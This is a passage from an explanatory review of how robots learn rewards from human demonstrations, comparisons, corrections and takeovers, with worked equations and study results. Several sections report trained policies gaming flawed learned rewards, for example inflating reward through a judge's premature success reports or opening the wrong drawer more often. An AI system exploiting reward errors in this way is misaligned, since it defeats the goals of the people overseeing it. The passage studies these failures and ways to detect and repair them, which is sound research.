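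Many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Two different rewards may also make the same actions optimal in the situations the robot has observed. The Boltzmann model addresses the first problem, since a constant reward would predict random choices, but it cannot determine the reward's scale, because doubling $w$ and halving $\beta$ gives identical predictions.

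The last kind of ambiguity is the most dangerous. If the guest sat on the left in every demonstration, "keep the blade away from the guest" and "keep the blade on the right" fit the demonstrations equally well. When the guest moves to the right-hand chair, a robot following the second reward would point the knife at them. More demonstrations would help only if the seating changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work showing that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

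Jeon and colleagues' warning about wrong models of the person also applies here. Skalse and Abate argue that no simple model of how people turn preferences into actions can be right, and cite experiments in which the resulting errors in the learned reward were large. Learning the model of the person from the same demonstrations does not easily solve this problem, because the same behaviour could come from someone who wants a safe table and plans well or from someone who wants the opposite and always plans as badly as possible.

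### When people do not demonstrate what they want

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 people drive in a simulator and later ride as passengers in four automated cars: one drove aggressively, one drove defensively, one drove like another participant, and one, without their knowledge, repeated their own driving. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall, participants preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they *believed* was theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own. One passenger, riding in the car that repeated their own driving, complained that it left more room than they would have.

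The study was small, most participants were under 25, and the simulator gave no sense of motion. The effect was significant in only two of four tasks, and in another the participants chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports the main finding. Most of its participants preferred a passive style to their own, so a car that copied its owner's driving exactly could still frighten them. The paper also raises the possibility that people will accept bolder driving as they come to trust the technology.

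Risk also distorts demonstrations. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or drive on. Most stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red before they got through, although driving on had the better expected payoff. In a second experiment, ten people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned a guaranteed 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stayed up but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

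One point is a small difference, and a person who prefers certainty is hardly irrational. But the Boltzmann model, applied to expected points, can never make the lower-scoring option the more likely one, however noisy it assumes the person to be. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people misjudge both payoffs and probabilities. A probability $p$ feels like

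$$\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

so with $\gamma=0.6$, for example, a 5% chance of a red light weighs as much as a 13% chance should. The new model predicted people's choices better, and a robot that used it got in their way less. The theory also covers people who take too many risks, but Kwon and colleagues tested that case only on simulated drivers. Their human participants erred towards caution.

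### What demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations make the beginning of learning much safer. A policy cloned from peeling demonstrations starts with the blade near the vegetable's skin, while a random policy might swing it anywhere. But cloning aims only to match the demonstrator, and current cloned policies fall well short of that. To improve further, a robot must eventually try its own actions, so demonstrations mostly delay exploration rather than replace it.

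Demonstrations also contain few accidents, because competent people avoid them and developers usually want clean examples. The cloning loss has no term for harm, so a two-centimetre error counts the same above an empty table as it does next to a hand. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer that people avoid breaking glasses, but it learns little about how much they mind. Suppose a shortcut would earn 1 point more than the careful route but break a glass, and 50 demonstrations all take the careful route. With $\beta=1$, the model gives each of those choices a probability of 98% if the penalty for breaking a glass is 5 points, and almost 100% if it is 50. Together, the 50 demonstrations favour the larger penalty by only about 2.5 to 1. Yet if a later shortcut earns 10 points more and also breaks a glass, a robot using the smaller penalty would take it, while one using the larger penalty would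 not. Some methods infer hard safety constraints instead of penalties, but they too have to work from what people did not do.

Demonstrations also lack examples of recovery from dangerous mistakes, because few people would stage one, such as tipping a pan of hot oil towards a guest, to show how to correct it. When the mistake is harmless, a teacher can deliberately start with the gripper in the wrong place and demonstrate the correction. Takeovers also supply examples of recovery whenever a person rescues a robot that has gone wrong.

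Basu and colleagues conclude that a car needs guidance besides its owner's driving. Passengers in their study could pick out a ride they liked even though they did not drive that way themselves. Bıyık and colleagues likewise use demonstrations only for a rough first estimate of the reward, then ask the person to choose between trajectories.

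## Learning from comparisons between robot trajectories

Many people who could never steer a robot arm to lay a table can still tell a good attempt from a bad one, and learning from comparisons requires only that of them. But the robot has to produce both attempts, including the worse one.

### The comparison loop

Preference learning usually repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy several times and records the rollouts. In the first round, demonstrations can take their place.
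2. A person watches two recordings and picks the better one.
3. A training algorithm fits the reward model to all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Another algorithm uses the reward model's scores to improve the policy, and the loop returns to step 1.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel on simulated robots and video games. People watched clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest.

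Returning to step 1 is essential. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

They also tested whether numerical scores could replace comparisons. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, even though a computer supplied the scores without error. This is probably because total reward varies widely from clip to clip and is hard to predict exactly, while a comparison only requires predicting which clip has the higher total.

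### Why real robots reuse old rollouts

Running a simulated robot takes only computer time, so Christiano and colleagues could use an *on-policy* algorithm. Like proximal policy optimization (PPO), it needs fresh rollouts of the current policy, because old rollouts don't show how the policy behaves after it changes.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used PPO in *CriticHack* to improve a simulated arm's policy for opening a drawer. One training run took 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, or 5,040 rollouts. XDOF's six workstations would need ten and a half days to run that many. Torne and colleagues used between 128 and 400 rollouts per task on a real arm, which would take less than a day at XDOF's rate. The tasks and starting policies differ, so these numbers aren't a direct comparison of the algorithms, but they show why few people run PPO on real robots.

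*Off-policy* algorithms can learn from human demonstrations and from rollouts of any policy, including older ones. *Offline* algorithms learn only from recordings, so the robot doesn't move during training. Many real-robot systems collect a batch of rollouts, retrain on everything recorded so far, and repeat. The robotics company Physical Intelligence improved a VLA this way in *π\*0.6* (2025). Failures fell by roughly half, and the robot more than doubled its hourly output on some of the harder tasks. Working in batches also lets people test each new policy cautiously before it runs unattended.

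A real robot can learn continuously if the algorithm needs few attempts. Liang and colleagues left a pretrained vision-language-action model unchanged and learned only which random noise to feed into it. Using scores from their reward model, Robometer, they raised a real arm's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and people intervened only to reset the scene.

### Freeform Preference Learning

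In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one rollout, the robot might use its gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it might use the spatula but drop the toast. If half of the annotators mind the fingers more and half mind the drop more, their overall preferences split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model gives both rollouts the same score. But if the annotators judge hygiene and handling separately, they all agree that the second rollout was more hygienic and that the first handled the toast better.

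Freeform Preference Learning collects those separate answers. The annotator watches two complete rollouts side by side, names the qualities to compare, such as speed, care or hygiene, and picks the better rollout on each. Torne and colleagues call each quality an *axis*. They show complete rollouts because short clips may come from different stages of the task and be hard to compare.

One reward model handles all the axes. It is a vision-language model that receives the camera images together with a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Its training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the axis label $\ell_k$ as an extra input:

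$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\sum_{k}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_\phi(\tau_k^{-}\mid \ell_k)-r_\phi(\tau_k^{+}\mid \ell_k)}}.$$

Here $\tau_k^{+}$ is the rollout the annotator preferred on axis $k$ and $\tau_k^{-}$ is the other one. The preferred rollout can differ between axes such as speed and care. Because the labels are ordinary words, the model can use its prior training on language to treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as nearly the same thing. The training set omits judgements that two rollouts are equal on an axis.

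The policy then learns from every recorded rollout, good or bad. Training resembles behaviour cloning, except that the policy also receives the scores that the whole rollout earned:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid s_t,\;\ell_1,r_\phi(\tau\mid\ell_1),\;\ldots,\;\ell_K,r_\phi(\tau\mid\ell_K)\big).$$

Torne and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, then add them to the instruction as text. A rollout in which the robot grabbed the toast with its fingers might carry the note "hygiene: -2.1". The policy learns from these examples which actions go with which scores. When the robot is working, the operator writes in high scores, and the policy produces actions like those that received high scores in training. A recording of a dropped plate is still useful because it shows the policy what a low score for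 care looks like. The operator has to avoid target scores far above any in the recordings, because they take the policy outside its training data.

### What the toast and table experiments found

Torne and colleagues compared Freeform Preference Learning with three alternatives on four tasks with a real arm, running 20 rollouts per method. Each method started from a pretrained VLA. The first alternative copied the demonstrations, and the second also copied the robot's own successful rollouts. The third used the same reward-conditioned training as Freeform Preference Learning but learned from a single overall verdict on each pair. They gave this third method three to six times as many pairs so that Freeform Preference Learning would not have an advantage from extra answers.

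| Task | Copying demonstrations | Also copying successes | Overall verdicts | Freeform Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying the table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into the requested bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The method's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method. The results for individual tasks are less certain. On the shorts task, the difference from using overall verdicts is five successes in 20, which could easily be chance. The table-laying figures are not multiples of one in 20, so they probably include credit for partly laid tables. Torne and colleagues also compared their method with the one from *π\*0.6*, which learns from success and speed, but report that comparison only for simulated tasks.

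Policies trained on success alone put the plates in the right places but often dropped them instead of setting them down. A dropped plate that landed correctly still counted as a success, so training did not favor lowering it gently. In a simulated task, policies trained on overall verdicts similarly released objects from too high above the target.

For the toast task, annotators made up their own axes. They gave at least 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, under 41 labels that fall into six topics. The researchers fixed the axes in advance on the other three tasks, so only the toast task tests the freeform part of the method. Labelling was 1.85 times as fast per judgement as with overall verdicts, because the annotator watches the videos once and then answers about five questions. Each pair takes longer, roughly 2.7 times as long by these figures. The extra time is worthwhile on a real robot,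 because every rollout uses arm time and may break a plate.

Separate axes also let the operator adjust the robot without retraining it. In the cube task, the operator requests one of three bowls by giving that bowl a high score. In a simulated task, the demonstrations placed a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy took about a third less time than one trained on overall verdicts.

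The same control could be misused, because a policy that has learned what careless movement looks like can presumably produce it on request. An axis also has no influence unless someone includes it in the prompt. Torne and colleagues' example prompt for laying the table lists scores for placement and formality but none for care or damage, although they collected judgements on both. Even when damage is included, it is one score among several and does not take priority as a safety constraint would.

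### Refining a knife policy from recordings

Collecting new rollouts is less attractive when the robot is holding a knife. Lin and colleagues refined their peeling policies without new exploration, using their existing 150 apple and 200 potato demonstrations. (They also collected 50 for cucumbers.) They used ratings instead of comparisons. Following a written rubric, a single expert gave each peel an overall score from 0 to 9 and sorted its thickness into one of six categories at half-second intervals.

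The researchers combined the two kinds of label into a reward between 0 and 1 for every moment. Thickness accounts for 85% of the reward on apples and 75% on potatoes. If the blade cuts far too deep, the reward is zero, however good the finished peel looks. The researchers then trained a model to predict the reward. On recordings not used in training, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert.

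Lin and colleagues then froze the cloned policy and trained a small network to add a correction to each of its actions:

$$a_t^{\text{final}}=a_t^{\text{base}}+a_t^{\text{res}}.$$

For each recorded moment, the correction should turn the frozen policy's action into the demonstrator's. The training loss weights each moment by $e^{\beta r_t}$, where $r_t$ is that moment's reward. With $\beta=3$, for example, a moment with reward 1 counts about eight times as much as one with reward 0.3, so the network mainly learns the corrections that produced good peels. A penalty on large corrections keeps the blade close to movements that already work.

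Each result comes from five trials. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a trial counts as a success if the peel scores above 3.

| | Frozen policy alone | With the learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, successes | 3 of 5 (23–88%) | 5 of 5 (57–100%) |
| Apple, mean score | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Potato, successes | 4 of 5 (38–96%) | 5 of 5 (57–100%) |
| Potato, mean score | 5.9 | 7.3 |

The intervals overlap widely, so the success counts alone do not establish an improvement. The scores are better evidence, especially for apples, but they come from the same rubric used for the training labels. Nobody tested whether other people would prefer the refined peels.

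The failed variants may be the more useful result for anyone working with dangerous tools. Lin and colleagues tried ten other ways of using the labels, including adjusting the whole policy instead of adding a correction, and using only the overall score. On apples, all ten succeeded less often than the frozen policy alone, and eight never produced an acceptable peel. Five trials give little evidence about any one variant, but together the results suggest that preference training can easily damage a working skill. Training from recordings avoids exploration, but the first test of the new policy still uses a real blade.

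### When the reward model learns the wrong feature

A reward model can answer nearly every test comparison correctly and still be dangerous to optimise. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, called this *reward misidentification*. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but nearly all the training rollouts approached from the front. On those rollouts, a reward that also depends on direction gives the same answers:

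| Position of the spoon | Minus the distance (cm) | Minus the signed distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

As long as the spoon stays in front of the person, the comparisons don't distinguish between the columns. The reward model learned something like the right-hand column, and a policy trained on that model tried to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

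Tien and colleagues trained the reward model on 52,326 comparisons, which a computer generated from the true reward. The model picked the better trajectory in 97.6% of new comparisons. Yet the resulting policy fed the person in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward, and the reward model scored the worse policy more than twice as high as the better one. In a task where the robot scratches an itch, the reward model picked the better trajectory in 93% of test comparisons, but the policy succeeded about 1% of the time.

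Missing information causes a similar problem. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spill the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The policy could do the task without seeing the food, because it succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. This matters for judging robots from video, which doesn't show grip force or temperature.

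Tien and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a penalty related to the one that keeps a text assistant close to its starting policy. Performance got even worse, although they think other versions might work. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the problem as a case of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that only accompanies the real cause. More data of the same kind would not help, as with the guest who always sat on the left.

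### Asking for reasons

When the comparisons fit two explanations equally well, the person can say which one is right. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the big box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model that relies only on colour makes no mistakes in training, but favours the small red box when the colours are swapped. The person can supply the missing information by adding "because the box is larger".

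To use that sentence, their method represents each trajectory as a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$ and the reason as another list $\psi$, then splits the first into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau)=\phi(\tau)-\phi_{\parallel}(\tau).$$

The reward splits into two parts in the same way. Suppose the preferred trajectory scores 3 points higher, with 1 point coming from the reason's direction and 2 from the remainder. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training uses only the total. In the stricter version of the new method, only the 1 point counts as explaining the preference, and the loss penalizes the other 2. Training therefore shifts the reward difference into the direction of the stated reason.

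This alone would not settle what "larger" looks like, since the network could still represent redness in that direction. The experiments solve this by combining two tasks in which the reason is the same but the larger cube's color differs. The larger cube is always red when the robot has to pick it up and always blue when the robot has to place it, so only size fits the reason in both tasks.

After the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model for the picking task chose correctly in 54% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Training on both tasks without reasons raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was still 78%. When the models worked from camera images, the ordinary one was right only 17% of the time because it had learned to follow colour, and adding reasons raised this to 71%. With four tasks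 and no images, however, reasons slightly lowered accuracy for pulling a cube. The experiments were simulated, and a computer generated both the preferences and the reasons, whereas real people give vague and sometimes wrong reasons.

Torne and colleagues' axes also give the learner the reason one rollout was better, but they keep a separate score for each reason instead of improving one overall score. Even with these reasons, a reward model could learn to score slowness as "care" if every careful rollout in the data also happened to be slow.

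### What a robot does with a flawed reward

Some failures are easy to notice. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained to assemble a nut using rewards from a general vision-language model instead of a person. The model often reported success too early. The agent exploited those errors, so its reward rose during training even though it never completed the task.

Luo and colleagues describe a failure that is much harder to notice. Their robot has to open the middle drawer. Training its policy with Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged.

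They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. After training with Robometer, the robot succeeded in 17.5% of trials, up from 10.8% before training on the reward, but it also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%, up from 8.3%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training was working and missed the increase in an error that could be dangerous in a kitchen, where the wrong drawer might contain knives.

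The explanation needs only the scores of the untrained policy's rollouts. If training maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence from the starting policy, the best possible policy changes the probability of each outcome $c$ according to

$$p_{\text{after}}(c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{before}}(c)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\mid c\big].$$

An outcome becomes more common if it scores well above average, even if it never scores above a success. Most of the robot's failures achieved little and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looks very much like opening the right one. The table gives a simplified calculation, with $\lambda=0.5$ and each outcome's score replaced by its average:

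| Outcome | Average score | Before training | Calculated after | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem for the same reason. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but mostly because many of the failures achieved little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

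Luo and colleagues turn the formula into a test that developers can run before training. The robot runs its starting policy between 120 and 512 times, a person or simulator labels the outcomes, and the developer checks whether any harmful outcome scores above the rollouts it could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. The test works only for kinds of failure that somebody has thought to label.

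When the test finds a problem, the researchers repair the reward by using a simulator to put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scoring the images again. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earns anything extra. On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as before the repair.

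*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic judges for robot policies, finds little research on how far a robot can optimise a learned reward before higher scores stop meaning better performance on the task. It suggests rescoring the final rollouts with a panel of models that were not used in training. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not those that several models share. Liang and colleagues had found that a rival model, RoboReward, often gave the highest scores for picking up the wrong object, and that robots trained on it learned to do so. Robometer avoided that error in their tests. On Luo and colleagues' drawer tasks, however, both models scored wrong openings about as highly as right ones, so checking one model's scores against the other's would not have revealed the error.

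Methods that learn from recordings avoid some of this danger because they keep the robot close to behaviour that people or earlier policies have already produced. The robot should therefore be less likely to discover something as strange as feeding the back of a head. These methods give less protection against opening the wrong drawer, which the untrained policy already did in 14% of simulated attempts. Training made this mistake more common, and weighting recorded rollouts by the same flawed scores could do so too. New human comparisons would correct the scores, but only after the robot had opened the wrong drawer often enough for people to see it.

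## Learning from corrections and human takeovers

Someone standing beside a robot arm can push its gripper away before it opens the wrong drawer. People can also correct a robot with words or by taking control of it. These *corrections* seem attractive for safety because a single intervention can prevent an accident and teach the robot to avoid the next one.

### A push on the arm

Many robots that work near people use impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if springs tied it to its planned path. The arm yields to a push and returns to the plan when the person lets go. If the plan takes a cup of coffee over a laptop, the person has to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued that people usually push because the plan is wrong, so the robot should learn from the push.

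Their robot first estimates the path the person wanted by bending its plan through the new position, leaving the start and end in place. Then it compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\alpha\big(\Phi(\tau_{\text{corrected}})-\Phi(\tau_{\text{planned}})\big).$$

As in inverse reinforcement learning, $\Phi$ lists a path's features and $w$ their weights. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much one push counts. Suppose the features are path length and closeness to the laptop, and the robot starts with weights of −1 and 0, so it wants only a short path. With a step size of 1, a push that produces the corrected path below changes the weights to

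$$(-1,\,0)+\big[(1.2,\,0.2)-(1.0,\,0.8)\big]=(-0.8,\,-0.6).$$

| Path | Length | Closeness to laptop | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.00 | −1.28 |
| Corrected | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.20 | −1.08 |

The corrected path now scores higher. The robot plans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so it will also keep away from a second laptop further along.

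The rule follows from the Boltzmann model after some simplification. Losey and colleagues look for weights that put the corrected path as far above the planned one as possible, minus a penalty for moving far from the old weights:

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau_{\text{corrected}})-\Phi(\tau_{\text{planned}})\big)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w-w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. It needs so little computation that the arm can learn while the person is still pushing.

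Ten people tried this on a seven-joint arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. On all three tasks, they spent less time and effort pushing when the arm learned than when it used impedance control alone. The researchers showed them the path to aim for, so the study did not test whether people would push consistently towards a preference of their own. People also have to touch the arm while it moves, so the learning robot keeps the springy impedance control, and pushing suits an arm carrying a cup better than one holding a knife.

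### When a push teaches too much

In the example, the weight on path length also changed, from −1 to −0.8, although the person only wanted to protect the laptop. This happened because the detour was longer and the update treats every difference between the paths as intended. Four more pushes that changed the features by the same amounts would reduce the length penalty to zero.

Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. Here that feature is closeness to the laptop, so the weights become −1 and −0.6, and the corrected path still scores higher, at −1.32 against −1.48. They tested this method on a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. This person had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at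 a time. With a simulated person who pushed accurately, the two versions behaved identically.

The remedy works only if the largest change is the one the person intended. If avoiding the laptop had lengthened the path by 0.7 instead of 0.2, the robot would have reduced its penalty for length and learned nothing about the laptop.

Some preferences also take several pushes to express. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm away from the wet patch squeezes the bag until they adjust the other. A robot that interprets each push separately learns that the person wants to squeeze the bag. A robot that waits for the final path before learning avoids some of this confusion, but it can't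 improve during the task.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of $K$ pushes so far:

$$D(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta^{K-k}\,w\cdot\Phi(\tau_k)-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert a_k\rVert^2.$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the path after push $k$, $a_k$ is the push itself, $\delta$ gives earlier paths less influence, and $\eta$ sets how much effort lowers the score. The robot also computes $D^{\ast}(w)$, the best score that anyone with weights $w$ could have achieved with the same number of pushes. It treats the weights as likely when $D(w)$ is close to $D^{\ast}(w)$. Someone who wanted to squeeze the bag could have done so with less effort and wouldn't have moved the second arm away again, so the robot treats weights that favor squeezing as unlikely. In tests with people, online and with real arms, this method identified their aims better than interpreting pushes separately or using only the final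 path.

All of these methods adjust features that the robot already has. A robot without a feature for laptops has to explain the push in some other way, perhaps as a preference for staying near the edge of the table. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, cites work by Bobu and colleagues in which a robot estimates whether its current model can explain a correction. If the estimate is low, the robot has reason to learn less from the push, but it still doesn't know which feature is missing.

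### Corrections in words

A person can supply the missing feature by naming it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method from MIT and New York University that uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model can add distance to the laptop and code to measure it, broaden the feature to cover phones and other electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

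FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven simple navigation scenarios, on a scale where 0 is the worst path and 1 the best. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX usually learned the intended reward after one or two sentences and kept it as the objects changed. Twelve people also corrected the arm with their own sentences and rated FLEX significantly better than the add-only method at understanding their intent. For safety, they watched simulated motion, because some competing methods moved the arm erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations on a real arm, but nobody corrected that arm while it moved.

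FLEX has limits that matter for safety. It uses a sentence to decide which features count, but not how much each one counts. "Stay even further away from the laptop" therefore adds nothing if distance to the laptop is already on the list. FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for unusual personal ones. Deleting a feature is riskier than adding one. If the language model wrongly removed distance to a guest in response to a sentence about a laptop, the reward could no longer penalise the robot for getting too close to the guest.

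Language can also correct a movement without changing what the robot has learned. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) presents CorrectVLA, in which a person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds a small movement to the VLA's actions in that window. After the researchers moved a robot's base, its VLA picked and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions. With one sentence for each failing run of ten trials, it succeeded in all 30 trials in each condition. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. The robot still never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, because the VLA abandoned those tasks after at most one step and CorrectVLA can't plan the remaining steps.

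Replaying a correction can also do damage. Applying the same small movement to all 50 attempts at one simulated microwave task rescued 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 successes. A verbal correction that fixed one mistake is therefore not safe to apply automatically to later attempts.

### Taking over the controls

When a push or a verbal correction isn't enough, a person can steer the robot for a while and then hand control back. These *takeovers* begin in situations the robot got into by itself.

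DAgger covers such situations without a takeover by asking an expert for the right action in the states the robot reaches. Before each new attempt, the robot trains on all the answers so far. The number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the task's length, but the expert has to label every state, including many that no competent driver would reach. According to *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), experts who label a moving car's actions without controlling it respond late and then over-correct. The car may also crash while they are labelling.

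Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take over. The expert watches, recovers the car when it starts to skid, and hands back control. The policy learns to copy only the expert's driving. This is easier for the expert and safer for the car, but the policy learns nothing from the periods when the expert was content to watch.

Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning also learns from the time when the expert does not intervene. It learns a value for each state and action, along with a threshold for what is good enough. Uninterrupted driving should score on the good side of the threshold, and the moments just before a takeover on the bad side. The expert's driving after a takeover shows how to get back to the good side. The robot learns that the middle of the road is better than the edge, even if the expert never demonstrates driving in the middle. In tests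 with simulated and real driving, the system learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples.

The method treats the supervisor's silence as approval. If the supervisor is looking at a phone when the table-setting arm passes a knife close to a guest, training marks that movement as good enough. HG-DAgger would add no training data from the same lapse. Learning from silence takes less human effort, but inattention can produce wrong training data.

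Wang treats the timing of a takeover as a more gradual signal, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm moving objects. Wang assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse from the person's point of view until they intervene, and that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaces. Each assumption produces training comparisons without asking people any extra questions. Comparing corrected movements with planned ones worked especially well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons based on the decline before the takeover were best for predicting when people would step in, with an average error of just under a second. Wang has not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it's unclear whether they would reduce takeovers.

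### Takeovers in reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, a robot can learn from the outcome of each attempt as well as from human takeovers. HIL-SERL (2025) does this on real robots. Zhao, Yan and colleagues explain in *BEE* (2026) that HIL-SERL adds human takeovers in situations where failure is likely, which provides examples the robot would rarely find by itself. Systems of this kind keep all experience in one store, copy the human-controlled parts into a second, and draw half of every training batch from each, so a few minutes of human control can influence training as much as hours of robot control.

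The *π\*0.6* system from 2025 adds a *critic*, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going. The critic's estimates determine the *advantage* of each chunk of $H$ actions, which measures how much better the chunk turned out than expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}r_i+V(s_{t+H})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose each step costs 1 point and the critic values the current state at −100, meaning about 100 steps remain. If the value after 16 steps is −80, the robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 16, and the advantage is $-16-80+100=4$. If the robot hesitates and the value stays at −100, the advantage is −16. Each chunk gets a "good" or "bad" label, which the VLA uses much like the scores in Freeform Preference Learning.

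#### Poor takeovers on humanoids

Both systems treat human takeovers as good examples. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, shows why this can fail on a humanoid robot. The operator wears a headset and motion-capture equipment, has to match the robot's posture before taking control of its body and hands, and can't feel what the hands touch. Even skilled operators often start by hesitating, pulling a hand back or continuing the failing movement. A robot trained on these takeovers with HG-DAgger learned to hesitate too, and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

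ROVE divides each takeover into a period of adjustment and a period of recovery. It places a 500-point penalty at the end of the adjustment, so the critic learns that everything before that point was leading to failure. The critic also scores the operator's recovery, and only the best 30% of action chunks receive the "good" label. Success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80% over three rounds of practice and takeovers, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 57% to 87%. The evaluation used 20 whiteboard trials and 30 toaster trials for each policy.

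ROVE's critic is deliberately optimistic. When it updates its estimate for a state, it gives outcomes above the estimate a weight of $\tau$ and outcomes below it a weight of $1-\tau$. Suppose half of the recorded attempts from a state were worth −60 and half −300. The ordinary average is −180, but with $\tau=0.9$ the estimate settles at −84. This makes sense for a whiteboard task, because the robot can learn to repeat the good recoveries and ignore the clumsy ones. It would be dangerous if the bad half involved burned hands, because the critic would rate the state almost as highly as if those attempts had never happened.

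#### Corrections as a constraint

Zhao and colleagues' method, BEE, also avoids copying people exactly. It leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy that adjusts its proposed actions. A separate model learns how people correct such proposals, including how consistent they are in each *dimension* of the action, for instance in each joint. Training then limits how far the robot's action may depart from the predicted correction:

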